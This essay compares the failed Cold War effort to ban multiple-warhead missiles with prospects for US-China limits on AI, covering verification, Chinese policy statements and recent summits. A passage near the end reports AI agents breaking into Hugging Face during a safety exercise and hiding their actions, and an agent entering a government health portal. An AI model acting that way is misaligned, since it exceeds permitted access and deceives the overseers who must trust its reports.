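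The United States flew its first MIRV test on 16 August 1968. Arms talks were to begin that autumn, but Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia four days after the test, and President Johnson left office before the talks could start. President Nixon did not open exploratory talks until November 1969, and the tests continued in the meantime. Gerard Smith, the head of ACDA, wanted to propose that both countries stop where they were, with no more missile launchers, no MIRVs and no missile defences. He warned that leaving some weapons out would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon forbade Smith to make the proposal, arguing that Moscow might answer a serious offer with propaganda.

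In April 1970 the two sides finally exchanged proposals:

| | American proposal | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

The United States had nearly finished testing, so a test ban would have constrained it little. It could have kept stockpiling warheads while the Soviet Union, which had tested nothing, could not develop any. The Soviet terms would have let Moscow catch up in testing, and would have replaced the test ban, the only limit outsiders could observe, with a limit on work inside factories.

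Kieninger concludes that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, added the inspections to make sure Moscow would refuse. The offer also satisfied a Congress that wanted a ban. Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, adds in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) that the United States also demanded inspections of Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and the dismantling of early-warning radars. Raymond Garthoff, the executive secretary of the American delegation, recalled in GBH's *Interview with Raymond Garthoff, 1986* (1986) that the delegation asked for permission to add a production ban without dropping any other demand, but Washington refused.

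The first American missiles with MIRVs entered service in mid-1970, according to *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World* (Potter, 1977), though Kieninger puts their deployment in 1971 or 1972. The Soviet Union began testing its own in the summer of 1973, five years after the first American test, and began deploying them in 1974.

In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, defended the new arms agreement by writing that the 1,710 American missiles it allowed carried about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 for the Soviet Union. The number of American missiles hadn't changed since 1967, when each land-based one carried a single warhead. Haig's Soviet figure looks high, since the Soviet Union had about 2,000 long-range missiles in 1972 and none with MIRVs. From 1974 the Soviet Union added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. Both arsenals eventually passed 10,000 long-range warheads.

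### Would Moscow have accepted a ban?

Garthoff gave two different answers. In 1986 he told GBH that senior Soviet officials believed their government would have agreed to a test ban, even though it would have left the Americans ahead. In a later interview on the National Security Archive's website, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and its negotiators could speak more freely, he said that Moscow had not yet made up its mind. He said "we'll never know", because the United States never made its best offer. The later answer is probably more reliable.

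Other evidence suggests that Moscow would have refused limits. American intelligence saw the first signs of a Soviet MIRV programme in June 1969. Krepon writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that hard-liners in both capitals considered MIRVs necessary. He quotes William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, as doubting that Nixon could have forced the Pentagon to accept a ban on both MIRVs and missile defences and then persuaded Moscow to agree.

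Smith's proposal would have been a good test of Soviet willingness to accept limits because it carried little risk. If the Soviet Union had cheated by testing MIRVs, American radar and satellites would probably have detected it, and the United States could have deployed its own MIRVs well before the Soviets did. The same reasoning made Bush's 1952 proposal to ban hydrogen bomb tests attractive. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, later argued that MIRVs were the only affordable answer to the growing Soviet missile force. That was a good reason not to give up MIRVs unilaterally, but Smith's freeze would have stopped the Soviet build-up too.

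### What the missed chance cost

In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. Five years later he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs. Krepon doubts that this regret was fully candid, because Kissinger had warned Nixon in a July 1970 memo that Soviet MIRVs would endanger American missiles. Kissinger seems to have foreseen the problem but misjudged how soon it would arrive. In 1972 he assured senators that the American lead in warheads would last for the five years of the agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs.

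Potter doubted that MIRVs made a successful first strike much more likely. By 1969 submarine launchers made up almost 30% of the combined total of American missile launchers and bombers, and MIRVs on submarines gave a country that was attacked more warheads to retaliate with. The Soviet Union had more to fear from a first strike because it kept about three-quarters of its strategic forces in fixed silos.

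Fear of a first strike was expensive even if the danger was small. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) describes the large American build-up of the late 1970s and early 1980s as mainly a reaction to the Soviet missile programme, of which MIRVs were the most important part. Two Russian specialists, Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin, argue in *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (Krepon, Wheeler and Mason, 2016) that early limits would have made the nuclear rivalry far less intense and dangerous. A ban could have prevented some of this expense and danger only if Moscow would have accepted it, and both countries would probably still have modernised their missiles in other ways.

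### Trying to recover the ban

Potter thought in 1977 that it was still possible to get rid of MIRVs, and proposed a ban on flight tests of land-based missiles that carried them. Armed forces fire a few missiles each year to check that they still work. The US Air Force had averaged 43 such launches and development tests a year since 1961, and said that cutting them to between five and ten would reduce its confidence in the missiles. Under the ban, commanders would gradually stop trusting missiles with MIRVs and replace them with single-warhead ones, and no inspector would need to look inside a warhead.

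In 1974 Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev instead agreed to a ceiling of 1,320 missiles with MIRVs for each country. To make the limit easier to check, American negotiators wanted to count every missile of a type that had ever flown with MIRVs, whatever it carried. This made verification possible, but the ceiling was so high that the Soviet Union could not have reached it before about 1981.

The START I treaty of 1991 began to reduce the number of warheads. In January 1993 George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II, which banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but allowed them on submarines. The US Senate approved it in 1996. The Russian parliament delayed, partly because of NATO's expansion and the cost of replacing Russia's best missiles. It approved the treaty in 2000 on condition that the United States kept the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. When the United States left that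 treaty in June 2002, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never taken effect.

The United States nevertheless went back to one warhead on each land-based missile under President Obama, as Peterson (2016) describes in *The Second Coming of MIRVs*. Russia kept its MIRVs, and by 2015 China had begun to deploy them.

The partial test ban of 1963 was more successful because its aims were narrower. It came too late to prevent the hydrogen bomb, as the 1952 proposal might have done, but it ended most new radioactive fallout by moving the signatories' tests underground. It restored the part of the earlier proposal that outsiders could still verify, but it did not undo what the two countries had learned.

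### What closes a chance for limits

Successful American tests were the first obstacle to a MIRV ban. After them, the United States could have deployed MIRVs as soon as an agreement broke down, while the Soviet Union would have needed years. Kissinger joked to the Soviet ambassador that Moscow was clever to suggest banning something that only the Americans had. China would face a similar disadvantage if it accepted a cap on training while American companies had better models and knew how to make them. But China's disadvantage would be smaller, because the American lead in released models is about half a year, compared with the five years between the first American and Soviet MIRV tests.

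Verification also became harder. Satellites and radar could detect a MIRV test, but once the missile was in its silo, nobody could count its warheads without looking inside. Similarly, a limit on training AI models is easier to check than a ban on possessing them, because training a leading model takes large data centres, while a finished model can run on far fewer chips.

Even a training limit needs tools that show what a data centre is doing. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent checks, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They caution that engineers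 have yet to build or thoroughly test much of this technology. Unlike satellites in 1970, these tools are not ready, so AI limits may become easier to verify as they improve, until better algorithms reduce the hardware that training needs.

Deployment creates another difficulty, because an agreement then has to remove weapons instead of preventing them. Switching off a data centre is easier than dismantling a missile force, and chips lose value within a few years. But Potter's method of letting untested missiles become less reliable would not work on models, because a copy of a model stays the same for as long as someone keeps the file.

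MIRVs also gained defenders at home. Potter expected resistance from the armed services and from researchers whose budgets depended on the technology. AI has far more defenders, since its developers sell to millions of customers and have investors expecting growth. A government could cancel a missile by refusing to buy it, but AI companies have other customers, so a government would have to regulate them.

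Finally, insincere offers reduce trust. By March 1969 the Soviet leadership already suspected that Washington was not really interested in disarmament talks, because Nixon had tied them to Soviet help in Vietnam. In May 1973 Kissinger proposed that the Soviet Union stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the Americans kept their own MIRVs, and Brezhnev rejected the idea. In private, Kissinger called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". An AI proposal designed to be refused would probably damage trust in a similar way.

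### What reopens one

The Soviet Union rejected a freeze in 1964 because it was behind, and negotiated seriously only as its missile numbers approached American ones. A cap on AI may likewise become more acceptable to Beijing as the gap narrows, though Washington might then want one less if it still hoped to pull ahead. The MIRV case also shows that the two sides need parity in the technology being limited. They had similar numbers of missiles by 1970, but were years apart in MIRV technology.

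A frightening crisis can make leaders more willing to compromise, as the Cuban missile crisis did before the 1963 treaty. It can also stop negotiations, as the invasion of Czechoslovakia did in 1968. An AI accident that threatened both countries would be more likely to lead them to compromise than an attack that each blamed on the other.

Monitoring improved once governments accepted more intrusion. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was the first to provide for full exchanges of data and reliable checks that each side had destroyed its weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies' *Nuclear Arms Reduction*. But it took new leaders to agree to this. Krepon notes that neither country would trade away major weapons until Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev were in power, fifteen years after the 1972 agreement. A change of leader can also cause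 a missed opportunity. Nixon's election delayed the arms talks by a year, during which the United States completed most of its MIRV testing.

### Which AI developments a later agreement could undo

| Development | Could the two countries reverse it later? |
|---|---|
| The pace of large training runs | Yes, if they can monitor large data centres |
| Data centres and stocks of chips | Mostly, by switching chips off or destroying them |
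| A model that its developer keeps private | Yes, unless someone has stolen or copied it |
| Published model weights | No, because anyone may hold a copy |
| Known training methods | No |
| Military and business uses | Partly, but slowly and at a high cost |

A government that stopped racing after two years could still slow the training of new models, but it could not withdraw methods or weights that others already had. Whether the two-year delay mattered would depend on what developers had released in that time. If a published model could help someone make a biological weapon, slower training afterwards would not remove that danger.

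The comparison with MIRVs is too pessimistic in one way. MIRVs were a single invention, and once the United States and the Soviet Union had both deployed them, it was too late to prevent them. AI developers keep producing new systems, so governments that fail to limit this year's models can still try to limit next year's. That advantage would shrink if AI began to speed up its own development, because governments would have less time to agree. The United States and the Soviet Union ran out of time even though they had about 20 months between the first MIRV test and their rival proposals.

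## What China has said and done about limits on AI

Since 2023 China's government has repeatedly called for AI to stay under human control. It has also promoted AI heavily at home, and its main diplomatic proposals set no limit on how powerful a country's AI systems may be. As in the Cold War cases, actions that require a government to give something up are better evidence of its willingness to accept limits than its statements are.

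### Human control and equal access

On 18 October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles. Beijing used it to ask governments to test AI systems according to their risk and to make sure that people always control them. Beijing also condemned the use of technological monopolies and one-sided sanctions to hold back other countries' AI, one day after the United States tightened its chip controls.

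Chinese officials have made the two demands together since. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. A year later the Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that such Chinese efforts were meant to foster "an open, equal, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI development", according to China Daily (2026). She added that AI did not belong to the major powers alone, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). In July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that "human wisdom and international consensus" should guide AI, according to Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) describes the speech as a call for worldwide cooperation.

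A government that planned to race could say all of this. It might even welcome a new international body, because founding one brings influence over the rules. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records a question from the state broadcaster about the suspicion that Beijing was using the Shanghai conference to win support from poorer countries and dominate AI.

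Instructions to officials at home are better evidence, since officials have to act on them. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, that AI brought new kinds of risk, and called for early warnings and emergency plans. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the head of the Ministry of State Security wanted faster work on a system for managing "AI security risks". But the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so officials who use it may be thinking of foreign hackers or political dissent rather than loss of control over AI.

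China's defence ministry has said that people must control all weapon systems that use AI, "to avoid technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Keeping that promise would restrict China's own army, but outsiders can't see whether a weapon's software leaves the decision to a person. The spokesman was also answering a question about American demands for unrestricted military use of AI, so the promise conveniently contrasted China with the United States. In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called the military use of AI an irreversible trend but said that China put risk prevention first, according to Fudan University (2026).

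### Rules and promises that affect companies

China's government has done more than most to regulate its own AI companies. Its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, and those on deepfakes and generative AI followed in 2023. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public generally has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. These requirements have delayed product launches. The search company Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie in March 2023 but didn't open it to everyone until the end of August, after regulators had approved it.

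These rules show that Beijing can make its developers wait, which it would have to do under any agreement. They are weaker evidence that it would limit what AI can do. Much of the required testing concerns political content, and the 2023 rules exempt systems not offered to the public. A developer could train a far more powerful model and use it internally without breaking those rules. China still has no comprehensive AI law, although the government said in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

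In December 2024 DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, found them similar to those that Western companies had made in Seoul earlier that year. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with "red lines" for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. If a model crosses one, its developer should suspend deployment, development or both. Chinese institutions proposed this conditional pause without any American concession in return. But other developers are free to ignore the framework, and it has not yet kept any product off the market, because the laboratory tested recent models and found that none had crossed a red line.

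Chinese developers have published little of their own safety testing. DeepSeek did not publish a detailed safety evaluation of r1 until September 2025, eight months after releasing the model, when it included one with a peer-reviewed article in *Nature*. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns against AI risks, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu its lowest grade. Its highest, for Anthropic, was only a C+. The institute acknowledged that Chinese companies depend less on voluntary disclosure because the state already regulates them. Some may run tests that they don't publish, but a foreign government can't use those to judge how careful Chinese developers are.

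China's counterpart to the British and American testing institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, offers limited help. Carnegie researchers concluded in 2025 that the association, a network of leading research institutions, existed mainly to represent China abroad.

### What Chinese scientists and the public want

Some eminent Chinese scientists have asked for limits that would apply to everyone. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, joined Yoshua Bengio and other Western researchers in proposing a direct restriction on capability: no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The scientists signed as individuals, and Beijing has not adopted their proposal. Lu and Cai (2025), in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, are more cautious. They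 see considerable room for cooperation on AI safety, common standards and keeping AI weapons from spreading, but want the two countries to concentrate on crisis management where national security is at stake.

Public opinion is weak evidence of whether China would accept limits on AI. In a 2024 online survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos warns that its Chinese samples are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. The question was also about products rather than limits, and someone who likes AI translation could still support a cap on training runs. The government could also agree to a cap without majority support.

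### Is the race an American story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the idea of a US-China race to superintelligence comes largely from American companies, commentators and officials. He writes that Chinese policy has focused on using AI throughout the economy, and that there is little evidence that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first. Like Rendall and colleagues, he fears that the idea of a race could become self-fulfilling.

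Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on later work with Ó hÉigeartaigh, examines who gained from the story of a race with China. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warned a congressional panel that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, also pressed for more military spending on AI to counter China. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) describes China as an all-purpose argument against slowing down. Allies of the technology industry criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for holding a panel on AI's threat to humanity with two Chinese scholars.

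This history explains why Americans heard so much about a race, but it doesn't show that China wasn't in one, since a company can profit from a true warning. Other critics question the evidence itself. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of taking its beliefs about China on faith. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes a contest between commercial platforms, where several can win, rather than an arms race.

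Statements by the heads of Chinese AI companies are some evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said that artificial general intelligence was only a beginning and that the final goal was superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long described general intelligence as his company's aim. Like their American counterparts, both men need investors and recruits, which may lead them to overstate their ambitions, but their companies train some of China's best models.

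State support is harder to interpret. Under the "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025, the government wants AI devices and agents in use across more than 70% of its target sectors by 2027. Fudan University puts the core industries of China's "intelligent economy" at over a trillion yuan. Qian warns that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. Most of this work puts existing AI into factories, hospitals and homes, which a government could do while accepting a cap on the largest training runs. But it would still need ever better models to meet its economic goals, and officials who have promised growth would resist a long pause.

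### The reply to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI supported the call. He also wanted to keep American restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Global Times' *AI development concerns common well-being of all humanity* reports that two days later the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun took a question about the proposed slowdown and Amodei's claim that Chinese AI endangered American security.

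Guo replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance, as translated in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He wanted all parties to promote the "open and inclusive" development of AI. Global Times has "spreading threat narratives" instead of "fear-mongering", which suggests that he was objecting to China being described as a threat, not to warnings about AI.

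Guo did not mention the pace of development in either version. He rejected confrontation, and by implication a slowdown in which China stays cut off from advanced chips. He neither rejected nor welcomed a slowdown in which both countries accept the same limits, though a government eager for mutual limits could easily have said so here.

Guo also had no offer to answer, because Amodei runs a company and can't commit the United States. The day before, President Trump had played down calls for his government to slow AI, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Suppose an American official had thought there was a 40% chance that Beijing was willing to accept limits on AI, and that a willing government would reply as Guo did 80% of the time and an unwilling one 95% of the time. Guo's reply should then have lowered the official's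 estimate only to 36%.

An editorial in Global Times, which belongs to the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, was much more hostile. According to La Opinión's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE.UU* (2026), its complaint was that Amodei wanted to "strangle" Chinese AI first and negotiate afterwards. The editorial objected to the chip restrictions, the campaign against distillation, and tighter security against the theft of model weights. A country that wanted equal limits could reasonably oppose the chip restrictions. The objection to protecting weights is harder to reconcile with that aim, because theft mainly helps whoever is behind, and any serious agreement would need to keep dangerous models out of criminals' hands. Yet the editorial also warned that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI.

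Two days after Guo spoke, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reported that Chinese experts believed Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate wanted to contain China. The experts also called for more coordination between major economies.

The clearest refusal came from Chinese advisers at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, who sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that one concern or another was no reason to hold it back. Gao seems to oppose a general slowdown even if both countries take part, since his objection had nothing to do with preserving an American lead.

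The Free Press Journal reports that he did accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, thought that evidence and market forces should set the pace, but he wanted the law to require companies to report incidents. He compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. Neither man speaks for the government. If its views are close to theirs, it would probably reject an offer to slow all AI development but might accept limits on particular dangerous systems.

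### The catch-up objection

Sceptics think a trailing state offers restraint in order to catch up. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Beijing uses every tool of state power to gain unequal terms for its companies. It says that in trade, China has access to foreign markets where courts enforce treaties, while protecting its own market. On this view, Beijing would treat an AI agreement the same way, taking American concessions and evading its own obligations.

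*How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) cites an OpenAI report that China-linked operators had used its models in influence campaigns about AI in the United States, where data centres have become a political issue. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in discrediting their opponents. But if the finding is right, someone in China may want the United States to slow down alone. A rival that prefers one-sided American restraint to mutual restraint is in a prisoner's dilemma, not an assurance game, and will cheat if it can.

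A trailing state that signs an agreement only to narrow the gap can still keep it. Suppose the state gets a payoff of 2 from racing, 3 from an agreement that both sides keep and 4 from cheating without detection. If the other side detects the cheating, both return to racing and the trailing state gets 2. Whatever its reason for signing, the state then does at least as well on average by complying as by cheating if inspectors have at least a 50% chance of catching it.

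The motive becomes a problem once the state has caught up. Racing from an equal position might then be worth 3.5 to it, so it would leave an agreement worth 3 even if inspectors caught every violation. Moscow might likewise have wanted different terms for multiple-warhead missiles once it had caught up in testing. An AI agreement would last longer if countries kept benefiting from staying in it, for example through access to chips that they would lose if they withdrew.

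How much China could catch up depends on the kind of limit. The United States has far more computing power, so it would reach an equal ceiling on training runs first. If both sides instead cut their computing power by the same percentage, the United States would keep its advantage, and Beijing would probably see the cut as an attempt to contain China. Even if only the United States slowed down, China would not gain the full length of the delay. In an example from ChinaTalk, American companies hold back new models for an extra six months, and Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from.

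### What offer would test Beijing

ABC News reports that Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power. Any serious offer would have to come from the American government and answer her question by specifying whether the chip controls would stay, ease or end. It would also have to apply to American companies and set a limit that soon requires China to give something up.

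| Offer to both countries | Method of checking | What Chinese acceptance would show |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious AI incidents | Comparison with company disclosures and outside research | Very little, because reporting is cheap and easy to do selectively |
| Keep training runs below a ceiling well above China's largest | Chip records and visits to data centres | Willingness to admit inspectors, but not to slow down |
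| Keep training runs below a ceiling that both countries' next models would exceed | The same | Willingness to give up progress for mutual limits |
| Let no AI system build its successor without human approval | Inspectors inside companies, access to logs and protection for whistleblowers | Willingness to open its most secret work |

The third offer would be the best first test of a general limit. A six-month limit would demand a real sacrifice from both countries without requiring either to trust the other for years. The fourth offer is closer to what Yao and his colleagues proposed and to the restrictions Gao accepted, so Beijing would find it harder to dismiss as an American tactic. But inspectors would struggle to check it, because a company can use AI to improve AI inside an ordinary-looking data centre.

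Suppose again that an American official puts the chance that Beijing is willing at 40%. If a willing government would accept the third offer half the time and an unwilling one only 5% of the time, acceptance would raise the estimate to 87%. Refusal would lower it only to 26%, because a willing government might also refuse if it distrusted Washington, thought it was being offered too little in return or feared that inspectors would discover how few advanced chips it had. Khrushchev refused inspectors for a similar reason. Washington could learn more by offering the same limit again with a phased easing of chip controls, and with inspections that confirm the size of training runs without revealing a country's total stock of chips. If Beijing refused that too, the refusal would be far stronger evidence for the sceptics' view than anything Guo said in September.

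## US–China talks on AI and the agreements not made

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI at five main meetings since 2024. They have agreed that people should control nuclear weapons and that each side should be able to warn the other about serious AI incidents. On the public record, neither has proposed a limit to the other on how powerful AI systems may become, so Beijing has never had to accept or refuse one.

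### Geneva and Lima

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, a month after the United States tightened its chip controls. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over the controls and did not expect the meeting to produce an agreement. By both governments' accounts, the American delegation complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on the technology. The delegations issued no joint statement and did not meet again while Biden was president.

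Neither government's account of the Geneva talks mentions a proposal for incident warnings, shared testing or a cap on AI training, so the talks reveal little about what either side would have accepted.

An American request made the same month got further. A State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to match a promise by the United States, Britain and France that only people would decide to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must control that decision, and both governments published the wording. Neither government gave up much by making this promise, since neither was known to be planning to let AI launch nuclear weapons. The promise included no way to verify compliance, and it left both countries free to use AI in warning systems, where an error could persuade a person to launch.

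### Beijing and Washington

In February 2025, the Trump administration declined to sign the non-binding closing statement of an international AI summit in Paris, though China signed it.

Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing on the subject, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presented the visit as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. A more hopeful assessment from Fudan University was that the summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two governments.

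US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September, days before Xi's visit to Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. China's commerce ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, although their officials had met in Geneva 28 months earlier. The Geneva talks seem to have left little for the new negotiators to continue.

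Xi's visit produced two agreements on AI. According to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms both and reports that the next round of the dialogue is due in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

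Trump publicly opposed limits on AI. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. On the morning of his talks with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. If he was right about China, the two countries did not miss a chance to agree on limits, because neither wanted them. But Trump had a reason to say this, since his refusal seems to matter less if China would have refused too. Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, which neither confirms nor contradicts Trump's claim.

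That week, Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council that governments begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and then set up a global alert system. The US and China agreed only to a two-country version of the alert system.

### What the incident channel can do

The channel was still not working in mid-November (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). Senior officials were relying mostly on direct contact with each other. The governments had not made clear which incidents would count or what a notification would contain (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

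Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the notification system. Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be one likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

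In such a case, a quick warning could stop the victim's government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Recent incidents involving AI agents make such an accident plausible. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal.

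The channel would not slow AI development, however, and agreeing to it is weak evidence that a government would accept limits. Suppose again that an American official puts the chance that Beijing would accept limits at 40%. If a willing government would agree to a channel 95% of the time and an unwilling one 85% of the time, Beijing's agreement should raise the estimate only to 43%.

### Shenzhen

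Bessent expected more from the next summit. On 10 November he said the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and repeated that people must always control the technology. It mentions no exchange of testing methods, no progress on the incident channel and no agreement about military AI.

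The next day Bessent announced such an agreement. According to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". His account is plausible because China's defence ministry had already called for human control of weapons that use AI. But without a shared text, nobody outside the talks can tell what the leaders promised. Bessent did not say whether it would count as human involvement if a commander approved an operation and then left AI to choose every target.

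He also said that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the understanding, and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. So the official who negotiated the agreements with China did not see them as an alternative to racing.

Trump's position was less clear. He told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The two remarks are compatible if he would accept rules agreed between Washington and Beijing but not rules from an international body, though he gave no details that would settle this. The two presidents were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

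### Retaliation and hardening

Each government has taken steps that the other considers hostile, and these may have made agreement harder. Officials confirmed this effect in some cases, while journalists and analysts have inferred it from the timing in others.

| American action | What followed | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Arms sales to Taiwan | China suspended nuclear arms talks in July 2024 | China's Foreign Ministry gave this reason |
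| Chip controls, 2 December 2024 | China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day | Mostly timing |
| A plan for "global dominance" in AI, July 2025 | Chinese supporters of guardrails found it harder to argue for them | One participant's remark, reported second-hand |
| Export restrictions on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, September 2025 | China imposed sweeping controls on rare earths in October 2025 | Mostly timing |
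| New chip rule, 16 November 2026 | China threatened countermeasures | China's commerce ministry made the threat in response |

The nuclear talks are weak evidence that the AI race closed off diplomacy, because Beijing cited Taiwan as the reason for their suspension. The suspension also did not end all nuclear diplomacy between the two countries. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons followed four months later, and on the day of the Shenzhen summit, Trump, Xi and Russian president Vladimir Putin signed a declaration on reducing nuclear risk, according to La Voce di Venezia's *Trump, Xi e Putin firmano una dichiarazione per ridurre il rischio nucleare* (2026).

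Chip controls are more closely connected to Chinese retaliation. Beijing officially justified its 2024 ban and its 2025 rare-earth controls as national security measures, but both came soon after American measures, and both governments later bargained over such restrictions. In the truce of October 2025, the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries and China its newest rare-earth controls. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists an end to Chinese "retaliation" against American chip companies among Beijing's commitments. Chinese officials may have learned that retaliation works, which would make them quicker to retaliate again.

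The truce did not stop the cycle. The November 2026 rule required licences for advanced chips going to data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Chinese companies could rent computing power. It took effect the day Trump and Xi met, although Trump had held back tougher limits before the trip, saying he didn't want to "insult China just before you get there". China's suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire later that month, which gave Beijing an easy way to respond.

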